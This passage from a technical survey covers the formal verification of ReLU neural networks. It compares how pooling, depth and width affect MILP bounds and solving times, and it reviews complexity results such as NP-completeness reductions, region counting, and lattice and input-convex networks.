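Moving max pooling before the ReLU, or rewriting it as ReLUs, doesn't change the function the network computes, so its accuracy stays the same. Replacing max pooling with average pooling or strided convolution produces a different network, which must be retrained. In a 2×2 window, max pooling keeps the strongest of the four responses, while a convolution with stride 2 computes only one of them, always at the same position. Whether this affects accuracy depends on what the filters and later layers can learn instead.

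In the verification experiments, Anderson and colleagues used a strided convolution with only four filters and no pooling, and their MNIST networks reached 97.2% and 98.0% accuracy. The three max-pooling networks of Ostrovsky and colleagues reached 93.7%, 96.2% and 86.6%, and the one in Ehlers's study reached 95.05%. Even a small network with strided convolution can therefore reach good accuracy on an easy dataset, but the comparison doesn't show that strided convolution is more accurate than max pooling, because the networks also differ in depth, number of filters and training.

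Bai and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by adding max-pooling layers to standard benchmark networks and adjusting the stride and padding to keep the number of parameters similar. But they used the modified networks to compare verifiers, not to measure how pooling affected accuracy or solving time. A direct test would train one architecture with each of the three layers, using the same data and training method, and report each version's accuracy, number of unstable neurons and solving time. It would also need to include a harder dataset than MNIST, because even very small networks do well on MNIST.

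## Depth against width

After choosing the activation function and the pooling, a designer still has to decide how to arrange the neurons. A network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and one with five hidden layers of 20 both have 100 ReLUs, so either encoding needs at most 100 binary variables. If one encoding takes longer to solve, the difference must come from the bounds, the size of the linear programs or the way the neurons depend on one another.

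### How bounds loosen with depth

Interval arithmetic ignores how a neuron's inputs depend on one another, and in a deep network it repeats this error at each layer, starting from ranges that are already too wide. Take the two hidden neurons from the branch-and-bound example again, this time with inputs a and b between −1 and 1:

- h₁ = max(a + b, 0)
- h₂ = max(a − b, 0)

Interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 4, but the two outputs cannot reach 2 together, and the true maximum of the sum is 2.

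A second layer with the same weights computes k₁ = max(h₁ + h₂, 0) and k₂ = max(h₁ − h₂, 0). Interval arithmetic bounds k₁ by 4 and k₂ by 2, so it bounds their sum by 6, but the true maximum of the sum is 4. The table continues with more layers of the same kind.

| Hidden layer | Interval bound on the sum of its outputs | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
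| 5 | 26 | 8 |
| 6 | 42 | 16 |
| 10 | 288 | 64 |

The interval bound grows by about 62% per layer, while the true maximum grows by about 41% per layer, doubling every two layers. The ratio of the bound to the true maximum fluctuates, but rises overall from 2 in the first layer to 4.5 in the tenth.

The loose bounds also create binary variables that the network does not need. In the third layer, the second neuron has the pre-activation k₁ − k₂, whose true range is 0 to 2. It is never negative because h₁ + h₂ is never smaller than h₁ − h₂ or 0. The neuron is therefore always active, as is the second neuron of every later layer. Interval arithmetic puts k₁ − k₂ between −2 and 4, so the neuron looks unstable. A linear program narrows the range to between −1 and 3, but the lower bound is still negative, so the neuron still looks unstable. Only three neurons in the network ever switch, however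 deep it is, but with ten layers interval arithmetic leaves eleven binary variables.

The weights in this example are special, but a rough calculation gives a similar result for an untrained network. ReLU networks are commonly initialised by drawing each weight at random with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. This keeps the typical size of the values about constant from layer to layer. If interval arithmetic has placed each of a neuron's n inputs between 0 and u, the neuron's upper bound is u times the sum of its positive weights, which on average is u·√(n/π). The bounds, however, therefore grow by a factor of about 2.5 per layer with 20 neurons per layer, and about 4 with 50.

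With 100 neurons in one hidden layer, the bounds grow by a factor of 5.6 between that layer and the output. With two layers of 50 the factor is 16, and with five layers of 20 it is 102. A narrow layer loosens the bounds less than a wide one, but the additional layers loosen them more overall.

Plate and colleagues found that interval bounds also grew exponentially with depth in a trained network with ten hidden layers. Linear programs reduced the bounds in the last layer by about two orders of magnitude, but the growth was still exponential.

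Grimstad and Andersson trained networks to imitate random quadratic functions and compared interval bounds with the best bounds they could compute. The interval bounds were 1.8 to 3.6 times as wide on networks with two hidden layers and 15 to 70 neurons. On networks with three hidden layers, they were 7.9 times as wide with 110 neurons and 6.7 times as wide with 160. Adding a layer seems to have loosened the interval bounds more than adding neurons did. The comparison is rough because the functions also had different numbers of inputs, and a one-second limit on each bounding problem may have left the best bounds loose on the largest networks.

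Better bounds also help more in deep networks. Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing all the bounds after each split of the input set helped more on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers than on a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions.

### What width adds

Each extra ReLU in a layer can add a binary variable, and its output adds a term to the weighted sum of every neuron in the next layer. Doubling the width of every hidden layer therefore doubles the maximum number of binary variables and quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers. Every linear program in the search then has more variables and many more coefficients. The longer sums also loosen the interval bounds by a further 41% per layer, according to the estimate above.

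If the total number of neurons is fixed, the effect of width on the size of the linear program depends on the number of inputs. The table gives the number of weights in a fully connected network with 100 ReLUs and one output.

| Hidden layers | Weights with 4 inputs | Weights with 784 inputs | Estimated growth of interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 500 | 78,500 | 5.6 |
| Two of 50 | 2,750 | 41,750 | 16 |
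| Five of 20 | 1,700 | 17,300 | 102 |

A single wide layer has the fewest weights and the tightest bounds when the network has four inputs. It has by far the most weights when the input is a 784-pixel MNIST image, because every neuron in the first layer connects to every pixel. A wide first layer is therefore a bigger drawback in an image classifier than in a network that approximates a function of a few variables.

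A network with one hidden layer also needs no bound tightening if its inputs vary independently, because its interval bounds are already exact. In deeper networks, exact bounds become harder to compute with every layer. A MILP that bounds a neuron contains up to 50 binary variables if the neuron is in the second of two layers of 50, and up to 80 if it is in the last of five layers of 20.

### Adding layers and adding neurons

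The clearest failures on deep networks come from Plate and colleagues, who gave Gurobi 300 seconds to minimise the output of networks with two inputs. With 50 neurons per layer and no penalty on the weights, Gurobi solved no network with more than four hidden layers. It failed with as few as three hidden layers on networks that approximate Ackley's function, which has many local minima. The results with 25 neurons per layer were similar.

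Each hidden layer adds 50 neurons, from 50 in the one-layer networks to 250 in the five-layer ones, so this experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of size. The networks also varied in accuracy. Four layers is also not a general limit. The researchers ran Gurobi on every network twice, once with interval bounds and once with tightened ones. For the networks trained without a penalty, it solved 151 of 360 problems across all depths, widths and activations. With the second-strongest penalty, it solved 358 of 360, including nearly all those from the deep networks.

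Pipada Sunil Kumar, Pourmousavi and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Efficient reformulations of ReLU deep neural networks for surrogate modelling in power system optimisation*. They report that width affects computing time much more than depth. They modelled a company that pays households to shift their electricity use and sells this flexibility in a Danish reserve market. A network predicts how much the company has to pay, and the MILP chooses how much flexibility to offer in each hour of the next day.

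The table gives the results for Gurobi's exact encoding, averaged over ten days with low market prices. Gurobi stopped after an hour or when the gap between its best solution and its proven bound fell to 1%.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Total neurons | Mean seconds | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 4 | 1% |
| 20, 20 | 40 | 87 | 1% |
| 10, 20, 10 | 40 | 15 | 1% |
| 5, 15, 15, 5 | 40 | 53 | 1% |
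| 2, 8, 20, 8, 2 | 40 | 3,600 | 55% |
| 5, 10, 5 | 20 | 2 | 0% |
| 20, 40, 20 | 80 | 3,600 | 127% |
| 50, 100, 50 | 200 | 3,600 | 884% |
| 100, 200, 100 | 400 | 3,600 | 236% |

With 400 neurons, Gurobi failed on eight of the ten days, and the 236% gap is the average for the other two. But the one-hour limit was already too short with 80 neurons.

Pipada Sunil Kumar and colleagues use "width" to mean the total number of neurons in a network with three hidden layers. In their depth test, they keep the total at 40. They therefore compare adding neurons with rearranging them, which is a different question from whether wide layers are harder than deep stacks. Even with the total fixed, going from one layer to five raised the mean time from 4 seconds to the one-hour limit.

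The times in between are uneven, since two layers took longer than three or four. The five-layer network also has only two neurons in its first layer, so its shape may matter as much as its depth. The experiment used only one architecture at each depth, so it can't separate the effects of shape and depth. Neither test held accuracy fixed.

The task helps explain why extra neurons were so damaging. The MILP contains a copy of the network for each of the 24 hours, so going from 40 to 80 neurons adds as many as 960 binary variables. An extra layer of 50 neurons in the experiments of Plate and colleagues adds at most 50. Gurobi also can't solve each hour separately, because flexibility used in one hour reduces what is available later.

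Prices also affect solve time. With the three-layer network of 40 neurons, Gurobi took 3 seconds on days with high prices, when the best offer is fairly obvious, and 15 seconds on days with low prices.

The power-system network has four inputs, but two have known values in each hour, which leaves two free inputs, as in the networks of Plate and colleagues. The power-system problem as a whole is larger, though, with 24 linked decisions instead of two.

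The conclusion about width also rests partly on a different kind of surrogate. Pipada Sunil Kumar and colleagues trained some networks with no negative weights after the first layer. If the optimisation problem minimises the output of such a network, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are enough to encode each ReLU, y = max(0, x). Raising a neuron's value can never lower the output, so minimisation pushes every neuron down to its true value. The encoding is then a linear program with no binary variables.

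These linear programs took 18 to 35 milliseconds with one to five hidden layers and 40 neurons. With three hidden layers, the time rose from 16 milliseconds for 20 neurons to 748 milliseconds for 400 neurons. Depth made little difference because this encoding does not use pre-activation bounds, so loose bounds cannot accumulate from layer to layer. Adding neurons still made the linear program larger. The method only works for problems that minimise the network's output, and it restricts the functions the network can learn.

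### Comparisons with equal numbers of neurons

Grimstad and Andersson's oil-production problem comes closest to a controlled comparison of depth and width. They trained a shallow set and a deep set of networks to predict the flow from eight wells and the pressure in two risers, the pipes that carry the oil up to the platform. Both versions of the MILP have 536 binary variables, so the total number of neurons is the same. Accuracy is similar but not identical, with a mean error below 1% for every type of network.

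The table shows what Gurobi achieved within an hour of searching with each method of computing the bounds. Some methods also used the known pressure at the end of each riser, which limits the output of the riser networks.

| | Shallow networks | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers, wells | 20, 20 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Hidden layers, risers | 50, 50 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Mean error, wells | 0.73% | 0.48% |
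| Mean error, risers | 0.30% | 0.42% |
| Interval arithmetic | gap of 7.5% | no feasible plan |
| Linear programs | gap of 4.7% | no feasible plan |
| MILPs without the output limits | solved in 2,383 s | no feasible plan |
| MILPs with the output limits | solved in 20 s | solved in 5 s |
| Time to compute these last bounds | 613 s | 10,161 s |

With the first three kinds of bounds, Gurobi found a production plan every time on the shallow networks but never on the deep ones. With the tightest bounds, the search on the deep networks took only 5 seconds, but computing the bounds took more than 16 times as long as it did for the shallow networks.

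The bounds on the riser networks fit this explanation. Interval bounds were 2.6 times as wide as the tightest bounds on the shallow networks and 20 times as wide on the deep ones.

Limiting each bounding problem to 60 seconds cut the total time for the deep version to an hour, compared with about ten minutes for the shallow one. A company that solves the same problem many times could compute the bounds once and reuse them. The deep networks, at 5 seconds per search instead of 20, would make up for the extra preparation after about 640 searches. But these times come from a single problem, so the difference between 5 and 20 seconds may be chance. The two versions are also slightly different problems, since their best plans differ by 1.4% in predicted output. The failure of the deep version with three kinds of bounds is stronger evidence than the search times. Grimstad and Andersson also report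 that they could not solve the problem within an hour using deep networks of more than 100 neurons.

They suggest that depth makes the problem harder by linking more variables. A neuron in the last layer depends on the on/off states of all earlier layers, so a decision near the input can affect a long chain of later ones. This probably contributes, but based on the 5-second search, loose bounds seem to have caused most of the difficulty in this case.

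Bunel and colleagues built a benchmark of 27 problems to study the effects of input size, width and depth one at a time. The networks decide whether an MNIST digit is odd or even. Most receive the digit's coordinates along the ten directions in which the images vary most, instead of its pixels. The base network has these ten inputs and four layers of 25 neurons. The researchers varied the number of inputs from 5 to 784, the neurons per layer from 10 to 100 and the number of layers from 2 to 7.

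Test accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 96.1% when depth or width changed, but the total number of neurons ranged from 40 to 400 in the width test and from 50 to 175 in the depth test. Verification took longer with more inputs and with wider layers, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the larger number of ReLUs. They draw no conclusion about depth, and they warn against generalising from so few networks.

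The benchmark was also too hard for the verifiers of its time. In the first version of *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) report that no method solved more than half of the problems within two hours. When verification times out on two networks, the experiment cannot show which is harder to verify.

The margin by which a property held or failed also affected how hard it was to verify, from easy at large margins to much harder at small ones. This complicates comparing architectures, because two networks with the same accuracy can satisfy the same property by different margins. A deep network may look harder to verify only because its outputs lie closer to the limit.

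### How well deep and shallow networks fit

The usual argument for depth is that a deep network can represent functions with more linear pieces than a shallow one with the same number of neurons. The extra pieces would justify harder verification if the task needed them. Most tasks in the experiments above did not need them, but all of those tasks were small.

Some networks in Bunel and colleagues' benchmark have similar numbers of neurons but different depths, which allows a rough comparison. A two-layer network with 50 neurons had a test accuracy of 95.71%, while four-layer networks with 40 and 60 neurons had accuracies of 95.75% and 95.81%. Among larger networks, one with seven layers and 175 neurons reached 96.07%, and one with four layers and 200 neurons reached 96.00%. The test set had 10,000 images, so differences of about a tenth of a percentage point are well within chance.

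The number of inputs affected accuracy far more. Accuracy rose from 87.3% with 5 inputs to 96.1% with 10 and 98.7% with 25. It hardly changed beyond that, and the network with all 784 inputs reached 98.6%. Reducing the images to 25 numbers therefore did not lower accuracy, and it removed most of the inputs that make verification slow.

In Grimstad and Andersson's study, the deep networks fitted the wells better and the shallow ones fitted the risers better. The deep riser networks had fewer parameters than the shallow ones (1,801 compared with 2,851), which helps if the aim is a compact model, but this did not make the MILP easier to solve.

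The power-system study measured fit more practically, by calculating the company's profit from the MILP's decisions under the true cost function. With 40 neurons, the average profit was 234 Danish kroner with one hidden layer, 233 with two, 171 with three and 209 with four. Gurobi solved all of these runs to within 1% of the optimum, so the differences mostly reflect how well each network approximates the true cost near the chosen offers. The single-layer network was also the fastest to solve.

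Larger networks fitted the training data better, but the company earned less with them. Average profit fell to 115 kroner with 200 neurons and became a loss of 18 kroner with 400, because Gurobi could not find good offers within the hour. If a network will be part of an optimisation problem, it therefore makes sense to start with one or two hidden layers and few neurons, and to add more only if the fit is too poor for the task.

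## Which architectures are provably hard or easy to check

Solving times describe particular solvers on particular networks, and a better solver may change them. Complexity theory covers how the time must grow with problem size for any algorithm, including those not yet invented. Its results identify which architectural features make exact checking hard, and a few restrictions that make it provably easy.

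A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can confirm in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for all the others. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but whether P equals NP is still open.

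For ReLU networks with linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The opposite question, whether a property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. A single input can disprove a property, but there may be no short proof that a property holds.

### How a logic problem becomes a network

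The 2017 Reluplex paper included a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both the NP-membership and NP-hardness parts of that proof.

Part of proving NP-completeness is showing that the problem is in NP. The 2017 proof used the counterexample itself as evidence, but didn't show that some counterexample can be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which linear piece each neuron is on. Once the pieces are fixed, finding the input is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length, which supplies the missing bound. Unlike the big-M encoding, this argument works for unbounded inputs.

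The other half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as some known NP-complete problem. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Sälzer and Lange turn a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs and one output:

y = Σᵢ [max(½ − xᵢ, 0) + max(xᵢ − ½, 0)] − Σⱼ max(1 − sⱼ, 0)

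Each input xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The value sⱼ is the sum of the three terms of clause j, with xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. The question is whether y can reach n/2.

The first sum contains a pair of ReLUs for each variable. Together they compute the distance between xᵢ and ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The first sum therefore reaches n/2 only when every input is a truth value. Each ReLU in the second sum checks one clause, outputting 1 if all three terms are false and 0 if at least one is true. The network's output is n/2 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula.

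For the single clause "A or B or not C", the target is 1.5. Setting A and B to false and C to true violates the clause, and y = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Changing C to false satisfies the clause and gives y = 1.5, which meets the target. If all three inputs are ½, the clause neuron and the pairs all output 0, so y = 0.

The LP relaxation of this network does not help a solver decide whether a formula is satisfiable. The pre-activations in each pair range from −½ to ½, and the top edges of their two triangles add up to exactly ½ for every value of xᵢ. When every input is ½, the relaxation therefore allows the pairs to output n/2 in total and the clause neurons to output 0. This allows y = n/2 for every formula, satisfiable or not, so the solver has to determine satisfiability by search.

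The 2017 proof also used ReLUs meant to force each input to 0 or 1, but with slightly different constants. Sälzer and Lange show that with those constants, the ReLUs allow every number between 0 and 1.

### How little architecture is enough

The construction shows that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-completeness. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when no neuron has more than two inputs with nonzero weights. If the network may also contain linear neurons, it remains hard even when every ReLU has only one such input. Restricting the weights and constants to three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number) doesn't make the problem easy either, although their proof for this case uses eight layers.

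All these networks have at least one input per variable, so the number of inputs grows with the formula. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) studies networks with a single input and many layers, each with only a few neurons.

One number stores all the truth values as base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and a ReLU network's output can't jump. In base 4, numbers starting with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those starting with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so the network can change its reading gradually between 1/2 and 3/4.

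For each clause, the network sets a flag to ¾, goes through the digits, and clears the flag by subtracting ¾ at the first digit that makes the clause true. The flags of earlier clauses move to later digits of the same number, and the final output is 0 only if the network has cleared every flag. This takes three neurons per layer and a depth proportional to the number of variables times the number of clauses.

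A verifier has to consider every number between 0 and 1, including those with base-4 digits other than 1 and 3. To exclude these, the network repeatedly applies a function that removes one digit at a time. The function maps x to 4x − 1 if the first digit is 1, to 4x − 3 if the first digit is 3, and to 1 otherwise. Starting from 7/16, it gives 3/4 and then 0, which marks a valid number. Starting from 3/10, it gives 1/5, then 1, and stays at 1.

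The function jumps at ¼ and ¾, so the network replaces the jumps with very steep slopes. Some invalid numbers close to valid ones then pass the test, but the slopes are steep enough that none of these numbers can make an unsatisfied clause appear satisfied. A fourth neuron in each layer carries the result of the test to the output.

| Neurons per layer | Input is any number from 0 to 1 | Input is a valid encoding |
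|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | open | NP-complete |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A network with one neuron per layer is easy to check because its output can only rise or only fall as the input increases. With L layers, the output has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, which an algorithm can list.

The result for four neurons assumes exact arithmetic with fractions of any length. For a formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, the steep sections are about 10⁻¹⁴⁸² wide, while the smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit floating-point format is about 10⁻³²⁴. Nobody would train or run such a network, but the theorem does rule out a general guarantee that narrow networks are easy to check.

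In November 2026, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, considered a network that repeatedly takes its own output as its next input, as happens when a neural controller acts at every time step. The network has four inputs, four outputs and four neurons per layer. They prove that it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The question is whether some starting point in one box ever leads to a point in another box, and its difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

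- If the limit is no larger than the written size of the problem, the question is NP-complete.
- If the limit is an ordinary number, so that 20 digits can stand for 10²⁰ steps, the question is NEXP-complete. Such problems provably take more than polynomial time, even if P equals NP.
- Without a limit, no algorithm can answer every such question.

The same work shows that checking a single pass through a network with four neurons per layer is already NP-complete when the four inputs range over a box.

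### How the activation changes the difficulty

Checking a network with only linear activations is in P, because it is a linear program. With piecewise-linear activations, the problem is in NP, by the same argument as for ReLU. *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) extends the analysis to other functions and shows that every nonlinear activation that is continuous on some interval makes the problem NP-hard, so no useful activation avoids the difficulty. Some common smooth functions, including arctan, are believed to make it harder than NP-complete problems.

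A network with x² as its activation can multiply two numbers, because pq = ((p + q)² − p² − q²)/2. With a few layers it can express any system of polynomial equations, and a counterexample exists exactly when the system has a real solution. Problems of this kind form the class ∃R, which contains NP and which most researchers believe is larger.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is in NP because, once the sign of each neuron is fixed, a linear program can check the rest. This argument fails for networks with squaring activations, which have no linear pieces. The counterexample itself may not be usable as evidence either. It can be irrational, as when it must satisfy p² = 2, or far too long to write down, since squaring the number 2 thirty times in a row gives a number with more than 300 million digits.

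Problems about ReLU networks can also involve products of unknowns. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists training as ∃R-complete even for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs, because the unknown weights of successive layers multiply each other. In verification, the weights are fixed, but Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that the usual proof for ReLU networks fails if the limit on changes to an image is a Euclidean distance, since linear constraints cannot describe a ball. A limit on the change to each pixel, or on the total change over all pixels, keeps the constraints linear.

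Nobody knows whether any algorithm can always give an exact answer when checking networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that checking these networks is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. *Verisig* (2018), a verifier for systems with neural controllers, had already connected the two problems in one direction. Its developers note that an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

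Allowing a small error brings the problem back to NP. In the version that Bournez and colleagues use, a verifier must answer yes if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and no if every output stays more than 2δ away. It may give either answer in between. They prove that this version is NP-complete for networks with six neurons per layer, given three assumptions about the activation:

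- It is continuous and not a polynomial.
- At some point it has a continuous derivative that is not zero.
- An algorithm can compute its values, and a limit on its slope over any bounded interval, in polynomial time.

Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and ReLU all satisfy these assumptions, so smooth activations are in the same class as ReLU if the user accepts a tolerance. Practical methods for smooth activations still use the approximations described in the section on activations.

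### Random noise on the weights

Hardness proofs use specially chosen weights, such as the matching constants of ½ and −½ in the pairs above. Trained weights do not match so exactly, and one might hope that a small random change to the weights would remove the hardness. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, benefits from such changes. It is slow on specially constructed problems but fast on average after random noise is added to their coefficients.

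*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, July 2026) shows that the same guarantee is impossible for ReLU networks, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms. An adversary first chooses the network. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, then changes every weight and constant. No exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average for every network the adversary might choose. The networks in the proof have one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and at most three inputs per neuron.

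Noise in the weights could easily change the answer in Sälzer and Lange's construction, because a single violated clause may shift the output by only a fixed amount, while the noise changes thousands of weights at once. Soltanalian starts from a stronger known result, that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses.

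A network with four ReLUs per clause turns this difference into a gap in its maximum output, which is a third of the largest number of clauses any assignment can satisfy. With m clauses, the maximum is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for the other kind. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on either side. The noise is expected to shift the output by at most about 0.009m. The margin and this bound both grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger than the expected shift in larger networks. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

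The theorem still concerns the worst network an adversary can choose. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to check, and larger amounts of noise could have a different effect.

### Counting linear regions

On each linear region of a ReLU network, the output is a linear function of the input, so solving one linear program per output constraint checks the property there. An algorithm that can list the regions can therefore check the whole network in time roughly proportional to the number of regions.

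A network with N ReLUs has 2ᴺ on/off patterns, but many of them may not occur for any input. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. The first line divides the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first at most once, so it adds at most two regions, and the third adds at most three. Three neurons therefore give at most 7 regions, one fewer than the 8 patterns. With 50 neurons the limit is 1,276 regions, compared with about 10¹⁵ patterns.

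With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and n neurons produce at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n neurons. For a fixed d, this grows no faster than a constant times nᵈ, which is polynomial in n. If d is at least n, the sum equals 2ⁿ and the bound rules nothing out.

In a deeper network, each layer can further divide the regions formed by the previous one. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known bounds. One bound multiplies the sums for all hidden layers, replacing d in each sum with the smallest width among the input and earlier layers. For two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, it gives at most 7 × 7 = 49 regions. A tighter bound gives 40 because it accounts for first-layer neurons that are off and so pass nothing to the second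 layer. With the same two inputs, six neurons in a single layer give at most 22 regions.

The next table applies the product formula to the three arrangements of 100 ReLUs from the previous section.

| Hidden layers | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 5,051 | 4.1 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Two of 50 | 1.6 million | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Five of 20 | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 9.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

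The bound rises steeply with depth when there are few inputs. With 784 inputs, the bound for every arrangement equals the number of on/off patterns, so it is not a reason to prefer a shallow network for images.

These are upper limits, and trained networks usually have far fewer regions, but some deep networks have exponentially many. The function 2·max(x, 0) − 4·max(x − ½, 0) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each further pass through the same two neurons doubles the number of rises and falls. After ten layers, the 20 ReLUs produce 1,024 linear pieces, while a single layer of 20 ReLUs with one input can produce at most 21.

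*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* turns the counting argument into an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm uses a known method to list the regions without trying every on/off pattern, and solves a linear program for each constraint in each region. Its running time is polynomial in the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed, but exponential in the number of inputs.

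Soltanalian used an even simpler method, hand-built enumeration, to check some small networks with 32 ReLUs and three inputs. The maximum over a cube lies at a point where three planes meet. There are 38 planes, 32 where a neuron switches and six that form the faces of the cube, so there are only 8,436 combinations of three to try.

The counting argument is consistent with the hardness results, in which either the number of inputs or the number of layers grows. Sälzer and Lange use one hidden layer but let the number of inputs grow with the formula, and the narrow networks have one input but growing depth. If inputs and layers are both fixed in number, the product formula is polynomial in the number of neurons, and an algorithm can list the regions one layer at a time. But the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers, so this guarantee is only useful when both are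 very small.

### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions of its input, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and returns the largest of these minimums. For example, max(min(x, 2 − x), 0) is zero until x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2, and stays there. The network can compute the minimums and maximums with ReLUs, just as max pooling can be rewritten with ReLUs.

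A network that takes nested minimums and maximums of N linear functions is almost as easy to check as a shallow network, although it looks deep. The N functions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the two functions in each pair are equal on one hyperplane. These hyperplanes divide the input space into regions where the order of all N functions stays the same. Within each region, every minimum and maximum always selects the same function, so the output is linear.

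With 20 linear functions there are 190 pairs, which limit the number of regions to 18,146 for two inputs, about 54 million for four, and just over 10¹⁶ for ten. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this limit on regions to prove that checking takes polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. If the number of inputs can grow, lattice networks can express 3-SAT too.

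Lattice networks can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function, including the function of any ReLU network, but they can be much larger. They store separate parameters for each distinct linear function, though only once if the function appears in several regions. The ten-layer zigzag above consists of 1,024 different linear functions, so a lattice version needs all 1,024 instead of 20 ReLUs. Converting a deep network to this form may therefore only move the exponential growth from checking time to network size. The architecture best suits functions with few inputs and few distinct linear pieces, such as simple controllers.

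### Input-convex networks

In an input-convex network, only weights applied directly to the input can be negative. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Each first-layer ReLU is a convex function of the input. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex, and so is a ReLU applied to a convex function, so the network's output is convex at any depth.

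Minimising such a network over a box is a linear program, as in the power-system study. Maximising it is still NP-hard. Soltanalian gives a simple example based on a graph, meaning a set of points with edges between some of them. Each point i has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network adds up

max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0) + max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0)

over all edges. Every weight after the first layer is 1, so the network is input-convex. Each term equals the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. Because the output is convex in each input separately, moving an input to 0 or to 1 never has to lower it. Some maximum therefore divides the points into a group at 0 and a group at 1, and its value is the number of edges between the groups. Finding the division with the most such edges is the MaxCut problem, which is NP-hard.

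For a triangle, the true maximum is 2, since one of the three edges always joins two points in the same group. The LP relaxation allows each edge to contribute 1 whatever the inputs are, so it gives 3. The true minimum is 0, which occurs when all inputs are equal, and the relaxation also gives 0.

Whether convexity helps therefore depends on whether the task is to minimise or maximise the network's output. Finding the cheapest plan with a convex network that predicts cost is easy because it is a minimisation. Proving that a predicted temperature never exceeds a limit requires maximising the output, and convexity gives no general guarantee that this is easy. Training a concave network, the negative of a convex one, would make maximising easy and minimising hard.

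Input-convex networks with direct connections from the input can represent every convex piecewise-linear function, because each of these is a maximum of linear functions. For instance, max(f₁, f₂, f₃) equals

f₁ + max(f₂ − f₁ + max(f₃ − f₂, 0), 0),

where the only weight between the two ReLUs is positive. Adding more linear functions lets the network approximate any continuous convex function on a box as closely as needed. It can't represent a function that rises and then falls, such as the lattice example above. In a classifier with two classes and one convex score, the inputs that score below the threshold always form a convex set. This is a severe restriction for images, where the average of two pictures of a cat need not look like a cat.

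### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some lower bounds on the running time of exact checking rely on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis that 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. Since Sälzer and Lange's construction uses only 2n + m ReLUs, the hypothesis implies that checking a network with one hidden layer takes time exponential in its number of ReLUs in the worst case. The exponent would also have to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, which supports the claim that no algorithm can do much better on such networks than listing the regions.

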